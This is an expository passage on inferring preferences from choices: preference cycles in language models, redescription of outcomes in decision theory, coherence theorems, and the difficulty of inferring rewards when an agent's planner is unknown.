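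| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Eight of the 28 results are exactly one component, although the first test rejected a single ranking with independent noise in those cases too. Something other than several rankings must explain those rejections, perhaps error rates that differ from pair to pair. The results close to five are also hard to interpret, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five components less reliably than smaller numbers in simulations. A count of 4.89 may reflect only that maximum.

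The components can represent mistaken factual beliefs rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third by population in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main component. Denver is the 19th largest American city. A cycle involving Denver comes from confusion about a fact, so anyone acting on the model's behalf should look up the answer.

The moral dilemmas are closer to a real disagreement. The mixture fitted to human answers has three components, which is unsurprising because the answers came from many different people. The largest, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. The next, with 26%, spares doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B has a single component that resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

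### Forecasting pairs nobody has shown the model

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's warning applies here because more components mean more parameters. Chawla and colleagues addressed it by dividing the pairs of items into five groups and predicting the choices in each group from the other four. Extra rankings can improve the fit to the pairs used in the analysis without necessarily improving predictions for new pairs.

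In most cases, the mixture matched or beat two versions of the Bradley–Terry model, one with coin flips and one without. Its gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Yet OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 components on city populations, so a high number of components is a poor guide to whether using several rankings improves a forecast.

This is reasonably good evidence that one score per item is often too simple, but weaker evidence that the models contain several rankings, because both alternatives tested used one score per item. A model that compares items on several dimensions, as Tversky's does, might have predicted the same choices as well or better. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot separate several rankings from noise that is correlated across items. They also have no independent evidence for the components, such as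 matching patterns in the models' written reasoning or internal workings. These gaps may not matter much for forecasting, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to treat each component as a point of view that deserves consideration.

### Do more capable models have fewer cycles?

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave each model two questions at a time, most of them from Quora, and had it answer the one it chose. They then counted how many sets of three questions formed a cycle. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between a general index of capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Six other measures of capability gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82.

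*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had reported a similar trend after asking models which of two described outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The newer result is harder to dismiss as a pattern only in what models say, because the models had to do what they chose.

However, part of the trend may come from position bias, since some models strongly favour the first option or the second. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices amount to coin flips, and about a quarter of its sets of three will be cycles. When Wang and colleagues removed the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. On a second task, in which models chose between pieces of professional work, removing the biased models left a correlation of −0.25,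 which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a model with cycles is incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair if the question is whether the choices fit a utility function. But an outsider can predict a position-biased model's choices from the order of the options, and she can cancel the bias by asking each question with the options in both orders. A cycle in the model's preferences would remain, so the filtered figures are more useful to her.

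The models also seem to have been asked about each pair only once, so the count includes accidental cycles. More capable models had stronger preferences as well as fewer cycles, and an agent that is rarely close to indifferent produces fewer accidental cycles. The drop in cycles could therefore reflect stronger preferences as much as better-organised ones.

### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

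The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also worked on *AI Revealed Preferences*, has argued that no amount of progress will remove the problem. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, considers a language model that gives the following probabilities to four rankings:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.4 |
| B over C over A | 0.2 |
| C over A over B | 0.2 |
| C over B over A | 0.2 |

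When asked to choose between two options, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to A over B, to B over C, and to C over A. If it always outputs the most probable answer, its choices form a cycle, because this amounts to a majority vote among weighted rankings. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the cycle appears in how often it gives each answer.

Goldstein makes two assumptions. The probabilities of the model's answers must fit together as if they came from one set of weights on rankings, and the weights must be sufficiently spread out. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, because if one ranking has more than half the weight, the most probable answer always agrees with it and there is no cycle. Even widely spread weights may not produce a cycle. For example, a model may be unsure how long a task it prefers, but if each ranking puts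 one length first and places lengths steadily lower on either side of it, majority choices over those rankings never form a cycle.

Goldstein also overstates when cycles can occur, claiming that a model that draws its answers at random can have them as soon as two rankings have some probability. If the two rankings are A over B over C and A over C over B, the model always picks A over both B and C, so no cycle of three is possible. Its choice between B and C will still vary from one occasion to the next.

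The argument is therefore compatible with the trend that Wang and colleagues found. It allows cycles to become rarer without disappearing, and we would expect stronger preferences if the weight were concentrating on fewer rankings. However, the trend counts against reading Goldstein's title as a forecast that language models will always be badly incoherent in practice.

Chawla and colleagues' results fit the trend less well, but don't contradict it. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest of their models, had the largest excess shortfall on jokes, moral dilemmas and city populations. Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model, had almost none on city populations but 0.086 on the moral dilemmas, close to OLMo's 0.092. Perhaps as models become more capable, the excess shortfall shrinks sooner on questions of fact than on questions of value, but seven models are too few to tell.

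In all these studies, each question was asked separately. Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid cycles within a single conversation, because its earlier answers become part of the text it continues. If it has already picked A over B and B over C, it can use those answers to avoid picking C over A. Someone who negotiates with a model in one long conversation may therefore find its preferences consistent, although asking each question in a new conversation would draw answers from the whole mixture of rankings.

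## When the cycle lies in the observer's description of the outcomes

The last two sections assumed that A is the same outcome whether the alternative is B or C. An observer who drops that assumption can explain away any cycle, so she needs a way to tell whether her new description of the outcomes captures something true about the agent or only removes the cycle.

### The guest who takes the small apple

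In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Sen (1993) argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) retells one of Sen's examples. A guest picks one of two desserts, and her friend eats the other. She chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one, so her choices form a cycle.

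The cycle disappears if the outcomes include what the friend gets. Taking the big apple and leaving an orange is fine, but taking the big apple and leaving a small one is greedy. However, this description has six outcomes, and each appears in only one of the three choices. Transitivity constrains only choices that share outcomes, so any three choices would have satisfied it. The new description is believable because politeness also predicts what the guest will do in other situations. For example, if the friend has already eaten, we would expect the guest to take the big apple.

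The size of the menu can matter too. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines another of Sen's examples, in which a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when offered only the two smaller slices. No fixed ranking of the slices allows both choices, because removing a slice she didn't choose should not change her choice between the other two. Economists call it menu dependence when the menu affects what an option means to the agent, as well as whether the agent can have it.

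Menus can also provide information. Sen imagines someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she has learned something about the acquaintance from the second invitation. An observer can check this by telling her about the cocaine and then offering only tea. If information explains her choice, she should still stay away. The guest with the cake is following a rule about what is on the plate, so telling her about a larger slice that nobody will serve should make no difference.

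### What Maurice turned down

The philosopher John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods* gives an example about the option a person rejects. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he doesn't want to look like a coward.

Let H(R) stand for staying at home after turning down Rome, and H(M) for staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Maurice then has a consistent ranking:

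H(R) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(M).

The same cycle can have a different cause. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but being in Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the option that needs two descriptions. If R(M) is Rome after turning down mountaineering and R(H) is Rome after turning down home, her ranking is

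R(M) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ R(H).

An observer cannot tell Maurice and Mauricette apart by their choices between pairs, but can by offering all three options at once. Staying at home would then make Maurice look like a coward, so he should choose Rome. Knowing she could stay at home spoils Rome for Mauricette, so she should choose mountaineering. The observer could also promise that nobody will ever learn what they turned down. Maurice should then prefer home to mountaineering, which would end his cycle, while Mauricette's should continue.

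The philosopher James Dreier proposed testing this more directly by asking Maurice whether he prefers H(R) to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him this choice, because if the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home means turning down mountaineering, not Rome. Mamou objects that Mauricette would fail this test although her preferences seem just as reasonable, and that someone else might pass it for reasons unrelated to the cycle. Maurice's answer may still be evidence, but an outsider learns more from choices she can offer.

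### Going round without complaint

A puzzle from online debates about money pumps has an agent move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If the agent cares only about which of the three it is in, being in A after ten thousand laps is no worse than never having left. It can lose only if it also cares about something that changes on the way, such as its money. In that case it has gone from "A with $10" to "A with $7", and has not returned to where it started.

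An observer who draws an arrow from A to B may mean that the agent prefers being in B to being in A, or only that it will go from A to B when it can. She has observed the movement and inferred the preference. For example, a person who flies to Paris and then flies home has paid twice to end up where she began, but the outcome she wanted was the whole trip. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) points out that this doesn't worry the traveller, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home.

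### A utility function for any behaviour

If a whole trip can be an outcome, so can a whole history of the world. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that knowing an agent maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict anything about how it will behave. He was answering people who thought that coherence theorems show that advanced AI will pursue goals.

His construction works for any policy. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

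U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy for T steps gets a total utility of T, the most any agent can get in that time. The policy therefore maximises total utility, even if it only makes a robot twitch on the floor.

The construction needs a repair if the agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose the policy makes a robot switch itself off at the third step, for a total of 3 points. A robot that refused would miss that step's point but would be ahead after two more steps that followed the policy. The repair is to award a point only if every action so far has matched the policy. A robot that refuses at the third step then stays at 2 points forever.

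If the policy involves coin flips, U can equal 1 for every action the agent sometimes takes. The policy still maximises U, but we can no longer tell from U how often the agent takes each action.

The argument is correct, but the utility function is useless for forecasting, because the observer must already know what the agent would do to fill in U for a history that has not happened yet. U also needs an entry for every history at which the agent might face an offer. If the agent accepts or refuses 20 offers in a fixed order, there are 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, such histories.

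Grace accepts that a utility function can fit any behaviour, but argues that coherence still affects which behaviour we should expect. She imagines an assistant program that buys a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it was trying to get a good membership and save money, and weighed the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

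The two explanations fit the same purchases but lead to different forecasts. If someone points out that the program is paying an extra dollar for nothing, a program that wanted this series of purchases should carry on, while one that wanted to save money should stop, provided it can notice and correct the problem. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the stop and the other arguing about where to go. Only the arguing couple is likely to drive off once they agree.

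### What it is reasonable to care about

Broome answers the problem by limiting which differences between outcomes count, and Mamou describes two versions of this answer. Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the requirement of indifference, an observer can describe outcomes as finely as she likes, but a rational agent must be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. If looking like a coward is not a good enough reason to prefer one outcome to another, Maurice's cycle is irrational under both versions, because the first treats H(R) and H(M) as the same outcome and the second requires him to be indifferent between them.

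Broome used this to argue against a view associated with David Hume, that reason requires preferences to be consistent with one another but never forbids a preference by itself. Broome argued that consistency forbids no pattern of actual choices if people can describe outcomes however they like, and that if they can't, reason must forbid some preferences. Mamou replies that the axioms apply only once someone has described what matters to the agent, and that they can't be used to test whether the description is right.

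Broome's limits on which outcomes to distinguish don't suit forecasting, because an observer needs to know what the agent cares about, even if it shouldn't care about it. Grace mentions an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Broome might well say that the day of the week is no reason to value a ball more. But an observer can forecast every trade by distinguishing Tuesday's balls from those of other days. Without that distinction, the agent's exchange rates will look inconsistent.

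Baccelli and Mongin also find such principles unhelpful, because the principles judge a redescription as it stands, even if it is incomplete. They would rather develop the redescription using decision theory and see whether it still works. They conclude that redescription saves the axioms only trivially in Sen's examples. For the Allais choices, they tried existing theories of regret and disappointment, and found that these could preserve the threatened axiom or reproduce the Allais pattern, but not both.

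The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. This seems promising for an observer, because the constraints make a redescription testable. For example, the claim that an agent's regret depends only on how much she would have won otherwise applies to every gamble whose alternative she can see, while the claim that she dislikes winning nothing in the first Allais choice explains only that choice. But Schwarz concedes that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility only over material goods and change the rule.

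### Too coarse or too fine

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agreed with Shah and doubted that formal coherence can be used to predict what real agents do. One of his examples is an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Its preferences form a cycle if the outcomes are cities, but not if the outcomes are whole journeys and it simply likes round trips.

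Neither snapshots nor histories work as a description of outcomes for every agent. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world at a single moment may not show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. An observer who allows only snapshots therefore can't represent this ordinary preference, which is about a history. But if the observer allows every history, Shah's construction applies.

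Ngo also pointed out that real agents never return to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back older and with new memories. Strictly speaking, then, no series of real choices can show a cycle over states. We ignore these differences because we don't expect them to matter, but no theorem establishes that they don't matter to the agent.

Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to rely instead on a looser notion of pursuing goals. This goes further than his examples require. An observer can test whether the sunburn matters to the agent by offering the same trip to a traveller with a sunburn and to one without.

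### Values on the final state only

John Wentworth and David Lorell avoid the triviality in another way in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by fixing in advance what the utility function can depend on. Their agent moves between states for a set number of steps, and each action leads to one known next state. The utility function depends only on the final state.

Let V(s, T) be the value of ending in state s at the final time T. Working backwards, the value of being in a state earlier is the highest value the agent can still reach from it:

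V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all states s′ that it can reach from s in one step.

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can be in either of two states at time t, and can move to x or y from either one. If the policy chooses x from one and y from the other, it can be optimal only if V(x, t + 1) = V(y, t + 1). If it then leads from x to a final state f, and from y to a final state g, f and g must have the same final value.

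An agent may have several inconsistencies of this kind, each of which forces two final states to have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state is equally good, so nothing the agent does matters. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some assignment of values in which the final states are not all equally good. The theorem therefore identifies the policies that could be aimed at some final state.

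For example, suppose an agent can reach any of three rooms from any other, and always stays where it is. Staying in A is optimal only if A is at least as good as B and C. The same applies to staying in B and staying in C, so all three rooms must be equally good. If the agent had a favourite room, it would do better to move there whenever it started in another.

The method also applies to an agent that pays a penny to move from A to B, B to C, or C to A, whenever it has the chance. Let V(A, 10) now stand for the value of ending in room A with ten pennies. Suppose that the agent has ten pennies, one decision left, and the option of staying where it is. For its purchases to be optimal, we need

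V(B, 9) ≥ V(A, 10), V(C, 9) ≥ V(B, 10) and V(A, 9) ≥ V(C, 10).

If it would always rather have more pennies in the same room, then

V(A, 10) > V(A, 9) ≥ V(C, 10) > V(C, 9) ≥ V(B, 10) > V(B, 9) ≥ V(A, 10),

which is impossible. No values over final rooms and pennies can explain this agent, unless it sometimes likes having fewer pennies.

If the agent could also earn rewards before the final outcome, Shah's construction would work again, because a large enough reward for each action outweighs everything later. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence rules out some behaviour when an agent is trying to affect things far from its current action. An incoherent agent may still be maximising something, but only something immediate, such as the pleasure of moving.

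The theorem also depends on how much the final state includes. If each state contains a complete record of the agent's route, two different states can never lead to the same next state, and every policy counts as consistent. The theorem can rule out a policy only when the description of the states leaves out some of the past.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in. A commenter objects that the proof starts by assigning values to outcomes, whereas a coherence theorem is supposed to derive those values from preferences. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a foundation for utility, but it matters less to an observer testing a particular guess about the agent's goal.

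### Three rooms and a penny

Suppose that an observer has watched this agent go round the rooms twice. At each step she offered it the next room for a penny, and it accepted all six offers. She considers three hypotheses:

- A cycle over rooms: the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each by more than a penny.
- A taste for change: it doesn't care which room it is in, but any move is worth more than a penny to it.
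- An error: it likes C best, then B, then A, and each difference is worth more than a penny. It pays to leave C only because it mistakes the door to A for the door to a better room.

She should repeat the offers to rule out random slips and give the agent an accurate map. If the agent was wrong about the door, it should stop paying to leave C, but the map should make no difference under the other two hypotheses.

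Some further tests, all with the map, give the following predictions:

| Test | Cycle over rooms | Taste for change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single choice between two rooms, starting from outside | Pays for B over A, C over B and A over C | Won't pay for either room over the other | Pays for B over A, C over B and C over A |
| A month in one room with the door locked | Makes the same three choices | Won't pay for one room over another, but pays to have the door unlocked | Makes the same three choices |
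| A random starting room, with either of the other rooms on offer | Pays for A to B, B to C and C to A | Pays for all six moves | Pays for A to B, A to C and B to C |
| A walk along the corridor and back to the same room | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

With a single choice, every room on offer is new to the agent, so a taste for change gives it no reason to pay for one over another. The month-long stay makes this clearer, because the agent can't treat the room as a stop on the way to the next one. If it still pays for B over A, C over B and A over C, its preferences are about the rooms rather than about moving between them.

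The random starting room matters because a taste for change can take several forms. An agent that wants a room it hasn't seen recently will refuse to go back to A right after leaving it, but if it starts in B with no earlier room to avoid, it should pay for A as readily as for C. The number of purchases can't distinguish the cycle from the error, because both predict three out of six. They differ in which moves the agent pays for, since it pays to go from C to A only under the cycle and from A to C only under the error.

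The walk along the corridor gives the agent only movement. An agent that pays a penny for it ends up where it started, and neither a preference cycle over rooms nor a ranking of them explains that choice. The agent could still be trying to get rid of its pennies, as the theorem allowed, so the observer should also offer to take a penny in return for nothing.

The agent may also have mixed motives. Suppose each move is worth two pence to it, and being in C is worth half a penny more than being in A or B. It will still go round for a penny a move, because even leaving C is worth one and a half pence to it. But with the door locked, it will pay up to half a penny to be in C. Varying the price lets the observer measure the two motives separately.

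### When a finer description is worth having

These cases suggest a working test. A redescription counts as evidence of a preference if it predicts choices that the observer did not use to build it and is shorter than a list of the choices.

The taste for change can pass the test, because one sentence, "Any move is worth more than a penny, and the rooms don't matter", predicts every result in its column of the table. Shah's utility function fails because it contains the full list of choices and doesn't predict the next one. Relabelling each option by its alternative fails for the same reason, since each new outcome appears in only one pair and so doesn't help predict the choice in any other.

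The same choices can be consistent under one description and inconsistent under another. Baccelli and Mongin give two descriptions of the cake guest's options that remove the inconsistency. One lists which slice she gets and which remain for the other person. The other calls the slices "largest", "next-to-largest" and so on. Only the second suggests a rule for a new plate, under which she should take the second-largest of four slices.

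The limit on length matters because, without it, an observer can explain away any failed forecast. If the agent refuses to leave B one morning, she can say that it likes change except from B in the mornings. If it refuses to leave C one evening, she can add another exception. Each exception is about as long as a description of the choice it explains, so she is gradually listing the agent's choices one by one.

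A short record gives little support to any explanation. One lap of the rooms takes only three yes-or-no answers to record, and any explanation is longer than that. After sixty varied offers, a single sentence that predicts nearly all the answers is shorter than a list of them. But length alone can't separate the taste for change from the cycle, because both explanations are short. To tell them apart, the observer has to make offers for which they predict different answers.

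How short a description is also depends on the observer's vocabulary. She could invent a word for "leaving A, B or C, but never B in the mornings" and then claim that the agent simply likes doing that. To guard against this, she can write down her description, in words she already uses, before she makes the next offer. Even then, a description that predicts every choice may fit more than one account of what the agent wants.

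## Inferring what the agent wants when its way of choosing is unknown

An observer may be able to predict every choice an agent makes and still not know what the agent wants. For example, a man who smokes every day and says he wishes he could stop may want to smoke and only be saying what people expect of him, or he may want to stop and keep failing. Both explanations fit everything he does and says. To choose between them, the observer has to know how what he wants affects what he does.

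### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and doing, such as skill, habit, bias and false belief. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

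Every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and returns π, so the policy rules out no reward function. Watching the agent for longer won't help, because the observer already knows what it does in every situation.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, already knew about milder ambiguities. An observer can't learn the scale of the rewards from behaviour, for example, but doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Two different rewards may also lead a rational agent to act the same way in one environment, but the observer can then watch it in another. When she doesn't know the planner, however, the possible rewards can imply different preferences, and watching the agent in more environments doesn't settle which reward is right.

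Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs that fit any policy. Applied to the smoker, they are:

- A rational planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The man wants to smoke exactly the cigarettes he smokes.
- A perverse planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, and the negative of that reward function. The man wants to avoid every cigarette he smokes, and always does what he wants least.
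- An indifferent planner, which returns the policy whatever the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere. The man wants nothing and smokes anyway.

The reward in the rational pair is Shah's utility function from the last section. Nobody would seriously propose any of these accounts, but a method for inferring what people want needs some basis for ruling them out.

Anyone who acts on the man's behalf risks high regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, M, between the values of the best and worst policies. If the helper's policy has value V under R, its regret is (best − V). Under −R the ranking of policies reverses, so its regret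 is (V − worst). The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out either R or −R.

### Why the simplest pair is not the answer

The three pairs look contrived, but they are very simple by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use. That measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A preference for theories that are simple in this sense therefore does not eliminate the pairs.

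Any planner and reward function that fit the agent's behaviour must together generate its policy, π. Applying a planner to a reward function takes hardly any code, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the three contrived pairs needs only a line or two more than a program for π, such as "return this policy" or "award 1 for doing what this policy does", so all three are close to the simplest pair that fits.

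The same method also produces a worse alternative, in which the reward is reversed. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if (p, R) fits the policy, (−p, −R) fits it too, and its description is only two minus signs longer. Even if the observer has found the right account of the smoker, another account of about the same length fits equally well, and in that one he wants the opposite of what he really wants.

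Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account is "0". The proofs therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't remove it either. That would exclude the three contrived pairs, but it would still allow a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the made-to-measure reward in the rest.

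Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the policy, because the pair has to specify which choices are biased and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people which of the Allais choices were rational. The answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

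A good objection to this part of the case is that the reasonable pair, even if very complicated, may be no more complicated than the policy. If people really have goals and a method of pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by applying that method to those goals. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because they contain that program plus something more. The argument might also prove too much, since a physicist could put the whole history of the world into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, yet we don't conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

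But the objection gives the reasonable pair only a small advantage in program length. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves a theory's initial probability, so a pair whose program is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as probable. Changing the programming language can easily shift the lengths by more than ten bits. Physicists can also change an experiment's conditions while keeping the laws fixed, but nobody can give the smoker new desires, leave his planner unchanged and see what he does.

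### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge one another's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. These "normative assumptions" cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Their poker example shows how such an assumption works. Alice has a full house that Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, and he has been playing as confidently as if he held them. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may hope to seduce Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call fits both rewards, even though one is the exact negative of the other.

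An observer could distinguish the two explanations by letting Alice see Bob's cards. If she sees that she has the better hand, she should call if she wants the money and fold if she wants Bob to win. But this assumes that Alice understands the cards and acts sensibly on them. The map test in the last section relied on the same assumption, because an agent that always does what it wants least would react to an accurate map in the wrong direction. Looking inside Alice's brain might also help, but only if the observer could tell which part represented Bob's cards and which part represented his manner.

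It is unclear how many assumptions an observer needs. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, people give a learning program a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", and these are enough for it to learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The program can predict that a psychologist will write a paper about bias, but treats the paper as more behaviour to explain rather than as information about what people want.

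A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the smoker smokes but approves when someone hides his cigarettes, the difference may reveal a bias, because his underlying preferences should be the same in both cases. This comparison probably reduces the number of labels an observer needs, but it works only if approval is less biased than action, or biased in a different way. People may approve of something because it sounds admirable, in which case the smoker's smoking would be better evidence of what he wants.

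### A preference that reverses with time

More specific assumptions about the planner can tell an observer a good deal. A well-studied example concerns delay. In hyperbolic discounting, an agent values a future reward at

value = amount / (1 + delay).

Suppose that someone can have 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12. With delay in days, she values them as follows:

| Day on which she compares them | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 |
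|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/13 = 1.15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 |

On day 0 she refuses the 10 and plans to wait for the 15. She is indifferent on day 7, and on day 10 she takes the 10. An exponential discounter, which multiplies value by a fixed factor δ for each day of delay, would never change its mind this way, because it compares 10 with 15δ² on every day up to day 10.

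An observer who assumes exponential discounting will find the two choices contradictory, since the first requires δ to be above about 0.816 and the second requires it to be below. If she instead assumes value = amount / (1 + k × delay), the choices are consistent. The choice on day 0 fits any k, but the choice on day 10 requires 10 > 15/(1 + 2k), so k must be above 1/4.

She can now forecast similar choices, but she can't tell from the formula whether the person really wants the 10 or the 15. One common answer is that the person wants the larger undiscounted amount, the 15, so taking the 10 is a lapse. This is a normative assumption too. It is a better fit for the smoker who wants to stop than for someone who has simply learned to enjoy the present.

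The person's behaviour also depends on whether she foresees the reversal. A naive agent expects to stick to its plan, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts its future choices and may try to prevent them, for instance by giving up the option of taking the 10. Sellers can write contracts that exploit this difference, as discussed in a later section.

An abandoned plan does not show in behaviour, so these models are hard to test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, examine a test that other economists proposed in 2021 for a related model, in which a sophisticated consumer gives everything after the present an extra discount. The test checks whether a single record of her spending satisfies certain equations. When interest rates are positive and falling over the three periods, every pattern of positive spending passes, so a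 pass is no evidence for the model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid use a consumer's choices from several budgets instead, and obtain conditions that those choices can violate.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time. Their agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, where she stops and eats. Beth avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

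In the model, an agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(α × EU(a)), where EU(a) is its expected utility with hyperbolic discounting. The number α controls the noise, so the agent chooses at random when α is 0 and almost always picks the best action when α is large. Five things describe an agent: its utilities for the restaurants, its beliefs about which are open, its discount rate k, its noise level α, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. If θ stands for all five, Bayes' rule gives

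P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The model initially treats all values of θ within set limits as equally likely, then gives more weight to those that make the observed route more probable.

If Alice knows which restaurants are open and the two doughnut shops in town are identical, the model implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café better than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't like it much better, or she would have resisted the doughnuts. If Beth's beliefs are uncertain, another possible explanation for her route is that she was heading to a nearby noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

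Evans and colleagues then gave the model data on three lunches by the same agent, who ate doughnuts twice and took the longer route to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

They compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments:

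- 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
- 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. The three most common kinds were also the three that the model rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences did better than time inconsistency, which fits the routes only for a narrow range of utilities.
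- 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café.

The agreement on explanations is impressive, but the last result is weaker evidence. With 50 people giving one answer each, 54% is well within sampling error of an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, while the model's 0.59 is a degree of confidence, so the two could be close even if people and the model reasoned quite differently. Still, many people clearly don't assume that someone prefers whatever she chooses most often.

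Agreement with human judges can show that a model makes the same assumptions they do, but not that those assumptions are true. Alice and Beth are drawings on a grid, so they have no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

Some mistakes about the planner do little harm. Suppose an observer sees someone choose doughnuts over the café two times in three, and assumes a noisy chooser with no biases. She infers that α times the difference in utility is ln 2, or about 0.69. If her guess for α is half the true value, she will think the difference is twice as large as it is but still get the order right.

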